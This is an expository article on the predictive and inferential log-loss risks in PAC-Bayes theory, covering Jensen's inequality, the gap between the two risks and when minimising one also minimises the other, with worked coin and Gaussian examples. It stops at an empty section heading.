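# Predictive and inferential risk in PAC-Bayes: Jensen's inequality and the gap between the two

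## What is being fitted, and what are the two risks?

Predictive risk and inferential risk both score a probability distribution over a model's parameters by how badly the model forecasts new data. Both use the same penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the observed outcome. To get the predictive risk, we average the forecasts over the distribution and then score the averaged forecast. To get the inferential risk, we score each parameter value's forecast separately and then average the scores. Because the negative logarithm is convex, the inferential risk is never lower than the predictive risk, and it is usually higher.

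Both scores matter in PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistical learning theory that dates from the late 1990s. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with high probability over the draw of the training data, the loss on new data lies within a stated margin of the loss on the training data. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) explains that the "Bayesian" half of the name comes mostly from the form of the bounds, which apply to a weighted collection of predictors and use prior knowledge. With log loss, the standard bounds limit the inferential risk. But users of a Bayesian model normally forecast with the weighted average, so *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* (2022) defines a separate "Prediction Risk". How useful a guarantee about the inferential risk is to a forecaster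 depends on the size of the gap between the two scores.

### The model and the distribution over its parameters

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|θ) over a single observation x, one for each value of a parameter θ. If x is the sex of a newborn child, θ can be the probability of a boy, and the family contains one distribution for every number between 0 and 1. If x is a measurement, the family might consist of all bell curves of width one, with θ as the centre. In a neural network, θ is the whole list of weights, perhaps millions of them. Many applications predict a label y from an input x, and then the family has the form p(y|x,θ). *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) uses the simpler form p(x|θ) and notes that its analysis also applies to classification, where the data are labelled and the distributions are conditional.

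The observations x₁, …, xₙ come independently from one unknown distribution ν, the truth. The standard theory depends on this assumption, which fails, for instance, when data drift over time.

Before seeing the data the learner fixes a prior r, a distribution over θ. In the traditional Bayesian reading r expresses beliefs. PAC-Bayes theory asks for less: r may be any distribution at all, provided that it does not depend on the training data. After seeing the data the learner chooses a second distribution over θ, written q, and this is the thing being fitted. The PAC-Bayes literature calls any such q a posterior, however the learner arrived at it. The Bayesian posterior is one choice among many, and it weights each parameter value by its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data:

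q(θ) ∝ r(θ) · p(x₁|θ) · … · p(xₙ|θ)

Another choice puts all the weight on the single value that makes the data most probable, which is the method of maximum likelihood.

From q the learner gets a forecast for the next observation by mixing the members of the family in the proportions that q prescribes. The result is the predictive distribution,

p_q(x) = E_q[p(x|θ)]

where E_q means the average over θ drawn from q. The average runs over probabilities, and averaging the parameters instead would generally give something else. Take two bell curves of width one, centred at −5 and 5, with equal weight. Their mixture has two humps and almost nothing at 0, whereas the average parameter describes a single hump at exactly 0. So a predictive distribution need not belong to the family it comes from, and much of what follows depends on this.

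In an invented example, a learner believes that a coin's probability of heads, θ, is either 0.2 or 0.8, and gives each value a prior weight of one half. Four tosses give three heads and one tail. That sequence has probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 under θ = 0.8 and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 under θ = 0.2, a ratio of 16 to 1. The Bayesian posterior therefore puts weight 16/17 on 0.8 and 1/17 on 0.2. The predictive probability of heads on the next toss is 13/17, or about 0.765, which equals neither value of θ.

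### Log loss and the distance from the truth

The log loss of a forecast p is −ln p(x), where x is the observed outcome, and it is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.010 nats if the forecast gave that outcome probability 0.99, 0.693 if it gave 0.5, 4.605 if it gave 0.01, and infinite if it gave zero. For continuous data, p(x) is a density, which can exceed one, so individual losses can be negative.

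Statisticians favour this penalty partly because it is what they call a proper scoring rule. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, give the definition: nobody can achieve a lower expected score than by forecasting the true distribution itself. Any other forecast costs something extra, and with log loss the extra cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence for short) between the truth and the forecast:

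KL(ν‖p) = E_ν[ ln( ν(x)/p(x) ) ]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping ν and p can change its value, so it is not a true distance, though people often call it one. Here the expectation is always over the true distribution, so the divergence is very large when a forecast gives almost no probability to outcomes that do occur.

Splitting the logarithm of the ratio and moving one term across gives the identity behind most of the later arguments:

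E_ν[−ln p(x)] = H(ν) + KL(ν‖p)

The entropy of the true distribution ν, H(ν) = E_ν[−ln ν(x)], is the expected loss of a forecaster who knows ν but not the outcome. For a fair coin, it is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

### The four risks

The names predictive and inferential risk come from Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2022), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, who define each of them once on new data and once on the sample. The true predictive risk is the expected log loss of the predictive distribution:

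P(q) = −E_ν[ ln E_q[p(x|θ)] ]

The true inferential risk has the logarithm inside the average over q:

R(q) = −E_ν[ E_q[ln p(x|θ)] ]

Neither can be computed in practice, since both contain the unknown ν. Replacing the expectation over ν by an average over the n training observations gives the empirical predictive risk and the empirical inferential risk:

P̂ₙ(q) = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln E_q[p(xᵢ|θ)]

R̂ₙ(q) = −(1/n) Σᵢ E_q[ln p(xᵢ|θ)]

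Applying the entropy identity to the predictive distribution gives

P(q) = H(ν) + KL(ν‖p_q)

The entropy term contains no q. Whatever the learner does with the data, the only part of P that can change is the divergence between the truth and the predictive distribution, so the q that minimises P is also the q whose predictive distribution comes closest to the truth in KL divergence. The same identity, applied to each parameter value separately and then averaged, gives

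R(q) = H(ν) + E_q[ KL(ν‖p(·|θ)) ]

which Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, uses in effect when separating "errors" (the divergences alone) from "losses" (the divergences plus the entropy). One practical consequence is that the level of a risk means little on its own. A predictive risk of 0.86 nats may be excellent or poor depending on H(ν), which the learner does not know. Differences between two choices of q are free of this problem because the entropy cancels.

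The same q can be used to forecast in two ways. The first is to average the forecasts p(x|θ), weighted by q, and P is the expected loss of that average. The second is to draw a new θ from q for each observation and forecast with p(x|θ) alone. R is the expected loss of this second method, over both the draws and the data. PAC-Bayes researchers call it the Gibbs predictor. Germain and colleagues describe it for classification, where it draws one hypothesis from the posterior and returns that hypothesis's label.

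Suppose now that the coin in the example is in fact fair, which the learner does not know. The posterior with weights 16/17 and 1/17 then has these four risks, in nats:

| | On new tosses | On the four recorded tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive risk (average the forecasts) | 0.858 | 0.563 |
| Inferential risk (draw one parameter) | 0.916 | 0.610 |

Subtracting the coin's entropy of 0.693 leaves a divergence of 0.164 for the averaged forecast and an average divergence of 0.223 for the single parameters. The empirical risks are much lower than the true ones because the learner fitted q to a lopsided sample of three heads in four. Minimising an empirical risk without any restraint makes this kind of overfitting worse.

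In this example, θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8 each score 0.916 against a fair coin, so R is 0.916 for every q, and a learner who looks only at R has no reason to prefer one q to another. But P varies with q. At an even split, the predictive probability of heads is one half, and P falls to 0.693, the lowest value any forecaster could reach.

### Inferring a parameter and predicting data

Morningstar and colleagues explain their choice of names with a story about Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1781 published one of the earliest Bayesian models. Laplace wanted to know whether a newborn is more likely to be a boy than a girl. He used the one-parameter family described above, with θ the probability of a boy and a prior that treats all values from 0 to 1 alike. Paris had recorded 251,527 boys and 241,945 girls between 1745 and 1770. The posterior belongs to the Beta family, a standard set of distributions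 on the interval from 0 to 1, and has a very narrow peak near 0.5097. Laplace computed the posterior probability that girls are more likely than boys, found it to be about 10⁻⁴², and called the conclusion that boys are more likely "as certain as any other moral truth."

Laplace wanted to learn about the parameter θ. His calculation helps very little in forecasting the next birth in Paris, because a forecast of 51 per cent for a boy has an expected log loss only about 0.0002 nats below that of a forecast of 50 per cent. One can therefore be nearly certain about θ and still know almost nothing about the next observation x.

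Morningstar and colleagues argue that much of science still shares Laplace's aim of estimating parameters. They cite the particle collisions at CERN and the Planck satellite's map of the cosmic microwave background, both of which help determine parameters of the universe. Machine learning mostly aims to predict, and a neural network's weights matter only through the forecasts they produce. This is why the score of the combined forecast is called "predictive" and the score used to find good individual values of θ is called "inferential".

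The name "inferential risk" can mislead. R is an expected log loss on data, just as P is, and does not measure how far a parameter is from its correct value. Two parameter values that give the same distribution p(x|θ) get the same score, however different the values are, and such duplicates are common in neural networks. A low R means that typical draws from q predict well individually, which is evidence about the parameter only if the distribution determines the parameter.

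Other authors use different names for the same quantities. Masegosa calls P the cross-entropy and R the expected log-loss. Watanabe calls P the Bayes generalization loss and R the Gibbs generalization loss, and pairs each with a "training loss". In *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020), "Gibbs risk" means the expected risk of the Gibbs predictor for a general loss, which equals R when the loss is log loss. McLatchie and colleagues contrast the "averaged scoring rule" with the score of the averaged model. In a PAC-Bayes paper, an unqualified "true risk" usually means R. The names from 2022 have had some later use. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) uses them to compare PAC-Bayes with stacking, a method that chooses the weights of several models by their combined predictions.

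### Well-specified and misspecified models

Whether the choice between P and R matters depends largely on whether the model is well-specified. A model is well-specified if it contains the true distribution ν, meaning that p(x|θ) = ν(x) for some single value of θ, and misspecified otherwise. Watanabe (2010) calls these cases "realizable" and "unrealizable" in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*.

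Laplace's model is well-specified if births are independent and all have the same chance of being a boy, because the family includes every probability from 0 to 1. The coin learner's model is misspecified, since its family contains only 0.2 and 0.8 and the truth is 0.5. A family of bell curves of width one is misspecified if the measurements spread more widely than that or cluster in two places.

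More data cannot fix misspecification, because it depends only on the model family and the true distribution. Models used in applied work are usually misspecified. Masegosa assumes misspecification throughout because virtually no model in use represents reality perfectly, and McLatchie and colleagues give the example of cosmology, where the standard model predicts an expansion rate for the universe that contradicts direct measurements. The definition of misspecification considers one parameter value at a time, whereas the predictive distribution can combine many.

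## Why is the inferential risk never below the predictive risk?

The ordering of the two risks follows from Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. If φ is a convex function and Z is a random quantity, then

φ(E[Z]) ≤ E[φ(Z)]

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The function −ln z is convex because its slope, −1/z, increases with z, so the curve falls steeply near zero and then flattens out. For example, its height is 1.609 at z = 0.2 and 0.223 at z = 0.8. The midpoint of the line between those two points has height 0.916, which is above the curve's height of 0.693 at z = 0.5.

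The proof for −ln takes one step. Let m be the mean of Z, and draw the tangent to the curve at m. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangents, so for every positive z

−ln z ≥ −ln m − (z − m)/m

Averaging both sides over Z gives E[−ln Z] ≥ −ln m, because m is the mean of Z and so the last term averages to zero.

### From one observation to the two risks

Fix a single observation x and draw θ from q. The probability p(x|θ) is then a random quantity, and its mean is p_q(x), the probability that the predictive distribution gives to x. Jensen's inequality yields

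−ln p_q(x) ≤ E_q[−ln p(x|θ)]

The left side is the loss of the averaged forecast on x, and the right side is the average loss of the individual forecasts on the same x. Since this holds for every x, it survives averaging over x drawn from the truth ν, and that average is the result:

P(q) ≤ R(q)

Averaging over the n training observations instead gives P̂ₙ(q) ≤ R̂ₙ(q), and Morningstar and colleagues state both versions together.

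The proof uses the true distribution ν only in the second step, and any other distribution over x would work as well. The proof also doesn't require the model to be well-specified, q to be a sensible posterior, or the sample to be large. The inequality is useful in PAC-Bayes theory because any upper bound on R is also an upper bound on P, with no further assumptions. The bound is looser for P than for R by the difference R(q) − P(q), called the Jensen gap, whose size does depend on q and ν.

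Take the coin learner again, with θ either 0.2 or 0.8, but let q give each value a weight of one half. The losses in nats are:

| Outcome | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.8 | Average of the two | Mixture | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1.609 | 0.223 | 0.916 | 0.693 | 0.223 |
| Tails | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.916 | 0.693 | 0.223 |

Both outcomes give the same average loss and the same mixture loss, so the risks found for a fair coin, R = 0.916 and P = 0.693, hold for any bias.

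Jensen's inequality compares the mixture's loss with the average loss of its members, so a single member can still beat the mixture. If the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, θ = 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.500 nats, below the mixture's 0.693. Whether the two risks have the same minimiser depends on whether some mixture can beat the best single parameter, which is a separate question.

### When the gap is zero

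The curve −ln z touches its tangent at m only where z = m, so the inequality is strict for any x where p(x|θ) varies across θ drawn from q. If both risks are finite, the Jensen gap is zero exactly when, for ν-almost every x, p(x|θ) is the same for q-almost all θ.

The simplest case with no gap is a q that puts all its weight on one parameter value. A widely spread q also has no gap if all the parameter values it covers describe the same distribution, or if their distributions differ only on outcomes that never occur.

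A zero gap does not mean the forecast is good. If a learner puts all the weight on θ = 0.2 when the coin nearly always lands heads, then P = R, but both risks are high.

### The gap as a change of belief

The gap has an exact expression in terms of Bayes' rule. Suppose that a learner holding q saw one new observation x and updated on it. The result would be

q_x(θ) = q(θ) · p(x|θ) / p_q(x)

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

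ln( q(θ)/q_x(θ) ) = ln p_q(x) − ln p(x|θ)

Averaged over θ drawn from q, the left side is the KL divergence from q to q_x, and the right side is the gap at x. Averaging over the truth then gives

R(q) − P(q) = E_ν[ KL(q‖q_x) ]

So the gap measures how far one more observation would move q, on average. We use the update only to calculate the gap, and q can be any distribution over the parameters. For the coins, a head would change the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.8), and the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.223, as before.

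*A Computational Theory of Surprise* (Baldi, 2002) defines how surprising data are as the divergence from an observer's prior to the posterior. It derives the same formula, the log probability of the data under the mixture minus the average log probability under the individual models. Baldi's example is television "snow". Every frame of random dots is extremely improbable, so its log loss is huge, but after a few seconds the viewer expects random dots and further frames change no beliefs. Here P is large and the gap is close to zero.

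Baldi also analysed a learner that updates on one observation at a time. For Gaussian data with known variance and unknown mean, the surprise of the next observation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. The gap of a Bayesian posterior closes at the same rate in this model because the posterior narrows.

Swapping the two distributions in the divergence gives KL(q_x‖q), which is 0.193 for the coins instead of 0.223. When the data come from the predictive distribution, the average of this swapped divergence is the mutual information between θ and x, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about a parameter. The mutual information is related to the Jensen gap but not equal to it.

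### The gap as a variance

Often a rough size is enough. Let u be the relative deviation of one member's probability from the mean, u = (p(x|θ) − p_q(x))/p_q(x). *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) uses this variable to rewrite the gap at x as

E_q[ u − ln(1 + u) ]

The paper points out that the function inside the average is never negative and is zero only at u = 0. For small u it is close to u²/2, so

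gap at x ≈ Var_q(p(x|θ)) / (2 · p_q(x)²)

For the evenly weighted coins, the variance is 0.3² = 0.09 and the squared mean is 0.25, so the approximation is 0.18, about a fifth below the exact value of 0.223. The next non-zero term of the expansion, the average of u⁴/4, adds 0.032 and brings the total to 0.212.

Because the squared mean is in the denominator, disagreement among the members widens the gap most when the mixture gives the outcome a low probability. A spread of 0.01 among the members' probabilities has little effect if the mixture gives the outcome a probability of 0.5, but a large effect if it gives 0.02.

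The approximation can be too small or too large. With the weights that the learner reached after four tosses, 16/17 on θ = 0.8 and 1/17 on θ = 0.2, it gives 0.017 nats for a head, where the exact gap is 0.036, and 0.180 for a tail, where the exact gap is 0.081. It is much less accurate when the members' densities differ by orders of magnitude. In the earlier mixture of bell curves centred at −5 and 5, one member gives the observation x = 5 almost no density, and the approximation is 0.5 nats when the true gap is 24.3. A guarantee therefore requires a safer denominator, such as the one Masegosa uses in a tighter bound on P.

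*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) studies ensembles of neural networks that forecast the El Niño climate cycle. According to the paper, the gap should grow for any convex loss if new inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs and the members' probabilities spread further apart. Its results for log loss show that pattern.

We can estimate the gap directly from held-out data, since both losses are easy to compute on each observation. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) supports this with a theorem for weighted averages of finitely many models. If each model's log loss has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, then so does the gap at a single observation. The average gap over n independent observations then typically differs from its expected value by an amount of order 1/√n.

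### Which other scores obey the inequality

The proof uses only the convexity of the log loss, so the same inequality holds for any loss that is convex in the forecast. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) lists log loss, squared error, absolute error and the Brier score (squared error applied to probabilities) among its examples. It traces the link between convexity and the value of averaging to work on decision theory from 1961.

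For squared error the gap is exactly a variance. If the members forecast p₁, …, p_B for an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), and p̄ is their mean, then

(p̄ − y)² = (1/B) Σ_b (p_b − y)² − (1/B) Σ_b (p_b − p̄)²

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). On either outcome, the two coin forecasts have squared errors of 0.64 and 0.04, which average to 0.34. The mixture's squared error is 0.25, lower by the variance, 0.09. The variance term does not contain y, so under squared error the gain from averaging can be computed before the outcome is known. Under log loss, the gain generally depends on the outcome, as with the gaps of 0.036 and 0.081.

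Wood and colleagues extended the identity to log loss in 2023, with a "diversity" term that again does not depend on the outcome. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that their combined forecast is a "centroid" of the members. For log loss, the centroid is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, whereas the predictive distribution is the arithmetic mean. For the weights 16/17 and 1/17, the centroid's gain is 0.047 nats on both outcomes. The diversity term is therefore not the Jensen gap R − P, although both are zero when all members agree.

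A proper scoring rule need not be convex. The spherical score, which divides the probability of the observed outcome by the length of the whole probability vector, is proper, but Mattei and Garreau show that with two outcomes its loss stops being convex once a forecast gives more than about 64 per cent to the wrong one. Suppose one forecaster gives the wrong outcome 70 per cent and another gives it 100 per cent. Their spherical scores, where higher is better, are 0.394 and 0, which average 0.197. The averaged forecast gives the wrong outcome 85 per cent and scores only 0.174, which is worse than the average of the two scores. McLatchie and colleagues include the spherical score among the rules that can be used to target the averaged model's score. With this rule, the average of the individual scores is not guaranteed to bound the averaged model's score.

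### Majority votes and the factor of two

PAC-Bayes theory developed around classification error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The natural way to combine classifiers in this setting is a majority vote weighted by q. The vote's error is not a convex function of the share of wrong voters, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when that share passes one half.

Suppose 101 classifiers have equal weight and, on every example, exactly 51 of them are wrong. A randomly drawn classifier then errs 50.5 per cent of the time, and the majority vote is always wrong. If exactly 50 are wrong on every example instead, the random classifier errs 49.5 per cent of the time and the vote is always right. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015) use a case of the second kind in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* to show that the average error can be a poor guide to the vote's error.

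The vote's error is still at most twice the average error, which is a weaker inequality. When the vote is wrong on an example, its error is 1 and at least half of the weight lies on wrong classifiers, so twice that weight is at least 1. When the vote is right, its error is 0, so the inequality holds automatically. Averaging over examples gives the result. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) note in *When are ensembles really effective?* that the factor of two cannot be improved in general, because some ensembles reach it.

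Such ensembles are rare in practice. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) considers three classifiers with independent errors and the same error rate p of at most one half. Their vote is never worse than its members, and at p = 0.3 the vote errs 21.6 per cent of the time. Theisen and colleagues replace independence with a milder condition called competence. Roughly, the wrong classifiers must fall somewhat short of half the weight at least as often as they exceed it by a similar margin. Under competence the factor of two disappears, and the condition held in all their tests on image, text and tabular data.

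The factor-two bound is still a poor guide to whether a vote is good. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* that the bound is uninformative once the average error exceeds one half, and that it approaches zero only if the average error does. They also describe a bound that takes some account of disagreement, in which the vote's error is at most four times the probability that two independently drawn classifiers are both wrong on the same example.

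Mattei and Garreau observed the contrast between the two kinds of loss in an experiment on images of skin lesions. They built increasingly large ensembles from random variants of one neural network to tell melanomas from benign growths. The log loss fell steadily as the ensemble grew. Accuracy over the whole test set followed no clear pattern, because it improved on the images that a very large ensemble would classify correctly and got worse on the others.

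### Forecasting with the average parameter

Averaging the forecasts of many parameter values means computing all of them, which is slow for a large neural network. It is faster to average the parameters once, θ̄ = E_q[θ], and forecast with p(x|θ̄). Jensen's inequality for −ln does not cover this predictor, because the inequality applies here to averaged probabilities, not averaged parameters.

For the coins, the average parameter and the mixture give the same predictions, because θ is itself the probability of heads. For the two bell curves, which of them has the lower risk depends on the true distribution of the data. On an observation at 5, the loss is 13.4 nats for the average parameter, 0, and 1.6 for the mixture. On an observation at 0, the loss is 0.9 for the average parameter and 13.4 for the mixture.

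Jensen's inequality also applies with θ as the random quantity. If the loss −ln p(x|θ) is convex in θ, the loss at the average parameter is no greater than the members' average loss. The loss is convex in the centre of a bell curve, and in the example the members' average loss is 25.9 nats at 5 and 13.4 at 0. But a loss can be convex in the prediction without being convex in the parameters (*Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, 2016). Convexity in the prediction guarantees convexity in the parameters when the prediction is an affine function of them, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

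Neural networks are not of this kind. A small example is a network that predicts the input times the product of two weights, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The weight pairs (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both multiply the input by 4, so they describe the same distribution, and a q split evenly between them has no Jensen gap. Their average, (0, 0), predicts zero for every input. If the true multiplier is 4 and the input is 1, the average parameter's expected loss is 8 nats above both P and R.

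Researchers call the step from a guarantee for randomly drawn predictors to one for a fixed predictor derandomisation. With log loss, the predictive distribution is a fixed forecast once q is given, and P ≤ R carries the guarantee over to it at no cost. For the average parameter, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, calculate the exact cost. Write L(θ) for the expected loss of θ on new data and L̂(θ) for its average loss on the training data. A PAC-Bayes bound on the average of L(θ) over q becomes a bound on L(θ̄) if one adds

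Ω = ( L(θ̄) − E_q[L(θ)] ) − ( L̂(θ̄) − E_q[L̂(θ)] )

The first bracket compares the average parameter with the average member on new data, and the second makes the same comparison on the training data. Lemire Paquin and colleagues also call such a difference a Jensen gap, but theirs can have either sign and is not R − P. The penalty is small if the difference generalises well. For smooth losses and a bell-shaped q, they bound it with quantities that measure how sharply the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, plus other terms that vanish as n grows.

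Placing all of q on θ̄ from the start would make the PAC-Bayes bound useless, because a point mass has infinite KL divergence from a continuous prior. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (2026) avoids this in a control engineering problem by applying the theorem to a spread-out q and then passing to its mean. The cost is quadratic and the system's response is affine in the parameters, so the guarantee carries over directly to the mean, and the gap between the two risks is exactly a weighted variance of the parameters under q.

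## When does minimising the inferential risk also minimise the predictive risk?

Lowering R lowers an upper bound on P, but the q with the lowest R may still have a higher P than some other q. Whether it does depends on the model and on the truth ν. To separate this question from the difficulty of learning from a finite sample, suppose we know ν and can compute both risks exactly.

### A linear risk and a convex risk

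Write L(θ) = −E_ν[ln p(x|θ)] for the expected log loss of a single parameter value. The inferential risk is the average of these losses, R(q) = E_q[L(θ)], so it is linear in q. If we blend two distributions q₁ and q₂ in proportions 1 − t and t, then

R((1−t)q₁ + t·q₂) = (1−t)·R(q₁) + t·R(q₂)

We assume that a best single parameter θ* exists, meaning one whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. R(q) is an average of L(θ) over q, so it is at least L(θ*), and a point mass at θ*, written δ*, attains this lower limit. In Masegosa's geometric description, a linear function has its minimum at the border of the set of possible solutions, and here the border consists of distributions that do no averaging.

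The predictive risk behaves differently. The predictive distribution p_q is linear in q, but P applies the convex function −ln to it, and therefore

P((1−t)q₁ + t·q₂) ≤ (1−t)·P(q₁) + t·P(q₂)

A convex function can have its minimum in the interior of its domain. Suppose a learner allows only two probabilities of heads for a coin, 0.2 and 0.8, and the true probability is 0.7. The expected losses are 1.194 nats for θ = 0.2 and 0.639 for θ = 0.8, so R is lowest with all the weight on 0.8, where P is also 0.639. Moving one sixth of the weight to 0.2 makes the predictive probability of heads exactly 0.7. P then falls to 0.611, the entropy of the coin, while R rises to 0.731.

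### Masegosa's condition

Masegosa gives the general answer as a lemma. The point mass at θ* minimises P if and only if, for every distribution q over the parameters,

KL(ν‖p(·|θ*)) ≤ KL(ν‖p_q)

This condition means that no mixture predicts better than the best single parameter. The proof uses only the identity P(q) = H(ν) + KL(ν‖p_q). If the inequality holds for every q, adding H(ν) to both sides gives P(δ*) ≤ P(q), so δ* minimises P. If it fails for some q, the same step gives P(q) < P(δ*), so δ* does not minimise P.

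The lemma can also be stated in terms of the minimum values of P and R. A point mass has no Jensen gap, so P(δ*) = R(δ*) = min R, and so min P ≤ min R for every model. They are equal exactly when Masegosa's inequality holds for every q.

The lemma's original wording refers to "a distribution minimizing" R, and the proof relies on a claim that every such distribution puts its weight only on parameters that describe the same distribution as θ*. That claim is false if two different distributions are equally good. When the coin is fair, 0.2 and 0.8 are equally good, so every q minimises R. The even split also minimises P, even though it predicts better than either parameter alone and so violates the inequality. Stating the lemma for the point mass, or for the minimum values, avoids the problem.

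*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives another example of a tie. The model contains normal distributions with variance one and means that are at most −1 or at least 1, and the true distribution is normal with mean 0. The means −1 and 1 then tie for the lowest expected loss. If the true distribution also has variance one, each has an expected loss of 1.919 nats, while an even mixture of the two has a predictive risk of 1.544 nats.

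An even mixture of two equally good but different forecasts has a lower expected loss than either, because Jensen's inequality is strict wherever the forecasts differ. van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, prove that if no mixture beats the best member of a model, then the best member is unique, apart from differences on outcomes that never occur. Therefore, when Masegosa's inequality holds, every minimiser of the inferential risk R also minimises the predictive risk P.

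### A test that takes one parameter at a time

Checking the inequality directly would mean comparing θ* with every possible mixture. Because P is convex, we only need to know whether a small step away from θ* lowers it. Let q_t put weight 1 − t on θ* and weight t on some other value θ. Then

P(q_t) − P(δ*) = −E_ν[ ln( 1 + t·( p(x|θ)/p(x|θ*) − 1 ) ) ]

Differentiating at t = 0 gives the slope

1 − E_ν[ p(x|θ)/p(x|θ*) ]

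If the average ratio is above 1, the slope is negative, and a little weight on θ improves the forecast. So if no mixture beats θ*, the following must hold:

E_ν[ p(x|θ)/p(x|θ*) ] ≤ 1 for every θ

The converse takes one more use of Jensen's inequality. Suppose that the ratio condition holds for every θ. Averaging it over θ drawn from any q gives E_ν[p_q(x)/p(x|θ*)] ≤ 1. Since the logarithm is concave,

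P(δ*) − P(q) = E_ν[ ln( p_q(x)/p(x|θ*) ) ] ≤ ln E_ν[ p_q(x)/p(x|θ*) ] ≤ 0

and no mixture beats θ*. The ratio condition and Masegosa's condition are therefore equivalent, although the ratio condition compares θ* with only one other parameter at a time.

Differentiating moves a limit inside an expectation, which Kleijn and van der Vaart justify. If y is the ratio minus 1, then as t shrinks to 0, ln(1 + ty)/t rises steadily to y where the ratio exceeds 1 and stays bounded where the ratio is below 1. The argument works even if the average ratio is infinite, in which case the initial slope of P is minus infinity.

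We do not need to identify θ* beforehand. Van Erven and colleagues point out that any parameter value that satisfies the ratio condition against all the others must be the best one, because the argument above also applies when q is a point mass.

For the coins, compare θ* = 0.8 with θ = 0.2. The ratio is 0.25 on heads and 4 on tails. If the true probability of heads is b, the average ratio is 4 − 3.75b, which is at most 1 exactly when b is at least 0.8. At b = 0.7 the average is 1.375, and mixing helps, as we saw. At b = 0.9 it is 0.625. The true probability is then above 0.8, so any weight on 0.2 moves the forecast further from it.

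A well-specified model always satisfies the condition. In that case p(x|θ*) = ν(x), so the two cancel inside the expectation and leave the total probability that p(·|θ) gives to outcomes that can occur, which is at most 1.

### Four fields that use the same inequality

Bruce Lindsay's work on mixture likelihoods in the 1980s and 1990s used a version of the test in which the training sample replaces ν. Lindsay wanted to find the mixing distribution that makes the data most probable, which is the q that minimises the empirical predictive risk with no penalty. This requires a test for candidates that are themselves spread out. The derivation above still works if we replace δ* by any candidate q₀, and shows that q₀ minimises P if and only if

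E_ν[ p(x|θ)/p_q₀(x) ] ≤ 1 for every θ

The left side averages to exactly 1 over θ drawn from q₀, so the ratio condition must hold with equality wherever q₀ has weight. For the coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the split of 5/6 and 1/6 gives an average ratio of 1 for both parameter values, so it is optimal. Replacing E_ν with the average over the n observations gives Lindsay's condition.

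A model may have no best mixture. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that one exists if θ ranges over a closed, bounded interval, p(x|θ) is continuous in θ, and at least one mixture has a finite divergence from the truth. Strict convexity makes the best predictive distribution unique. The q that produces it is also unique if different choices of q give different predictive distributions, as happens with bell curves of fixed width when the truth has a density.

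Researchers in density estimation found the inequality separately. van Erven and colleagues credit the log-loss result to Jonathan Li's 1999 doctoral thesis and to later work by Andrew Barron. Li showed that the ratio condition holds for every convex model, meaning one that contains all mixtures of its members. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove the same fact by moving a little mass towards another member, as in the derivation above, and use it to study where a Bayesian posterior settles when the model is wrong. According to van Erven and colleagues, many convergence proofs for Bayesian methods assume a well-specified model only to obtain this inequality, so the proofs also hold for any misspecified model that satisfies it.

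Information theorists call the member of a set closest to ν a reverse information projection, "reverse" because the minimisation is over the second argument of the KL divergence. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024), in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, trace the idea to a 1984 paper by Csiszár and Tusnády. They characterise the projection by the same ratio condition and likewise explain it as a statement about slopes. Their version requires no assumptions about the model or the truth, so the projection may have a total probability below one.

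Larsson and colleagues study the projection because of its role in hypothesis testing. An e-variable is a non-negative function of the data whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the hypothesis, so a large value counts as evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that the data come from some member of the model. The expected value of ν(x)/p(x|θ*) under p(·|θ) is the average ratio in our test, so ν(x)/p(x|θ*) is an e-variable exactly when no mixture has lower predictive risk than θ*.

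If the true probability of heads is 0.9 and θ* = 0.8, the bet pays 1.125 on heads and 0.5 on tails. Its expected payoff is 1 if θ = 0.8 and 0.625 if θ = 0.2, so the bet makes no profit on average when the hypothesis is true. If the true probability is 0.7 instead, the bet pays 0.875 on heads and 1.5 on tails. Its expected payoff is then 1.375 if θ = 0.2, so a large payoff is no longer sound evidence against the model.

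### Kinds of misspecification

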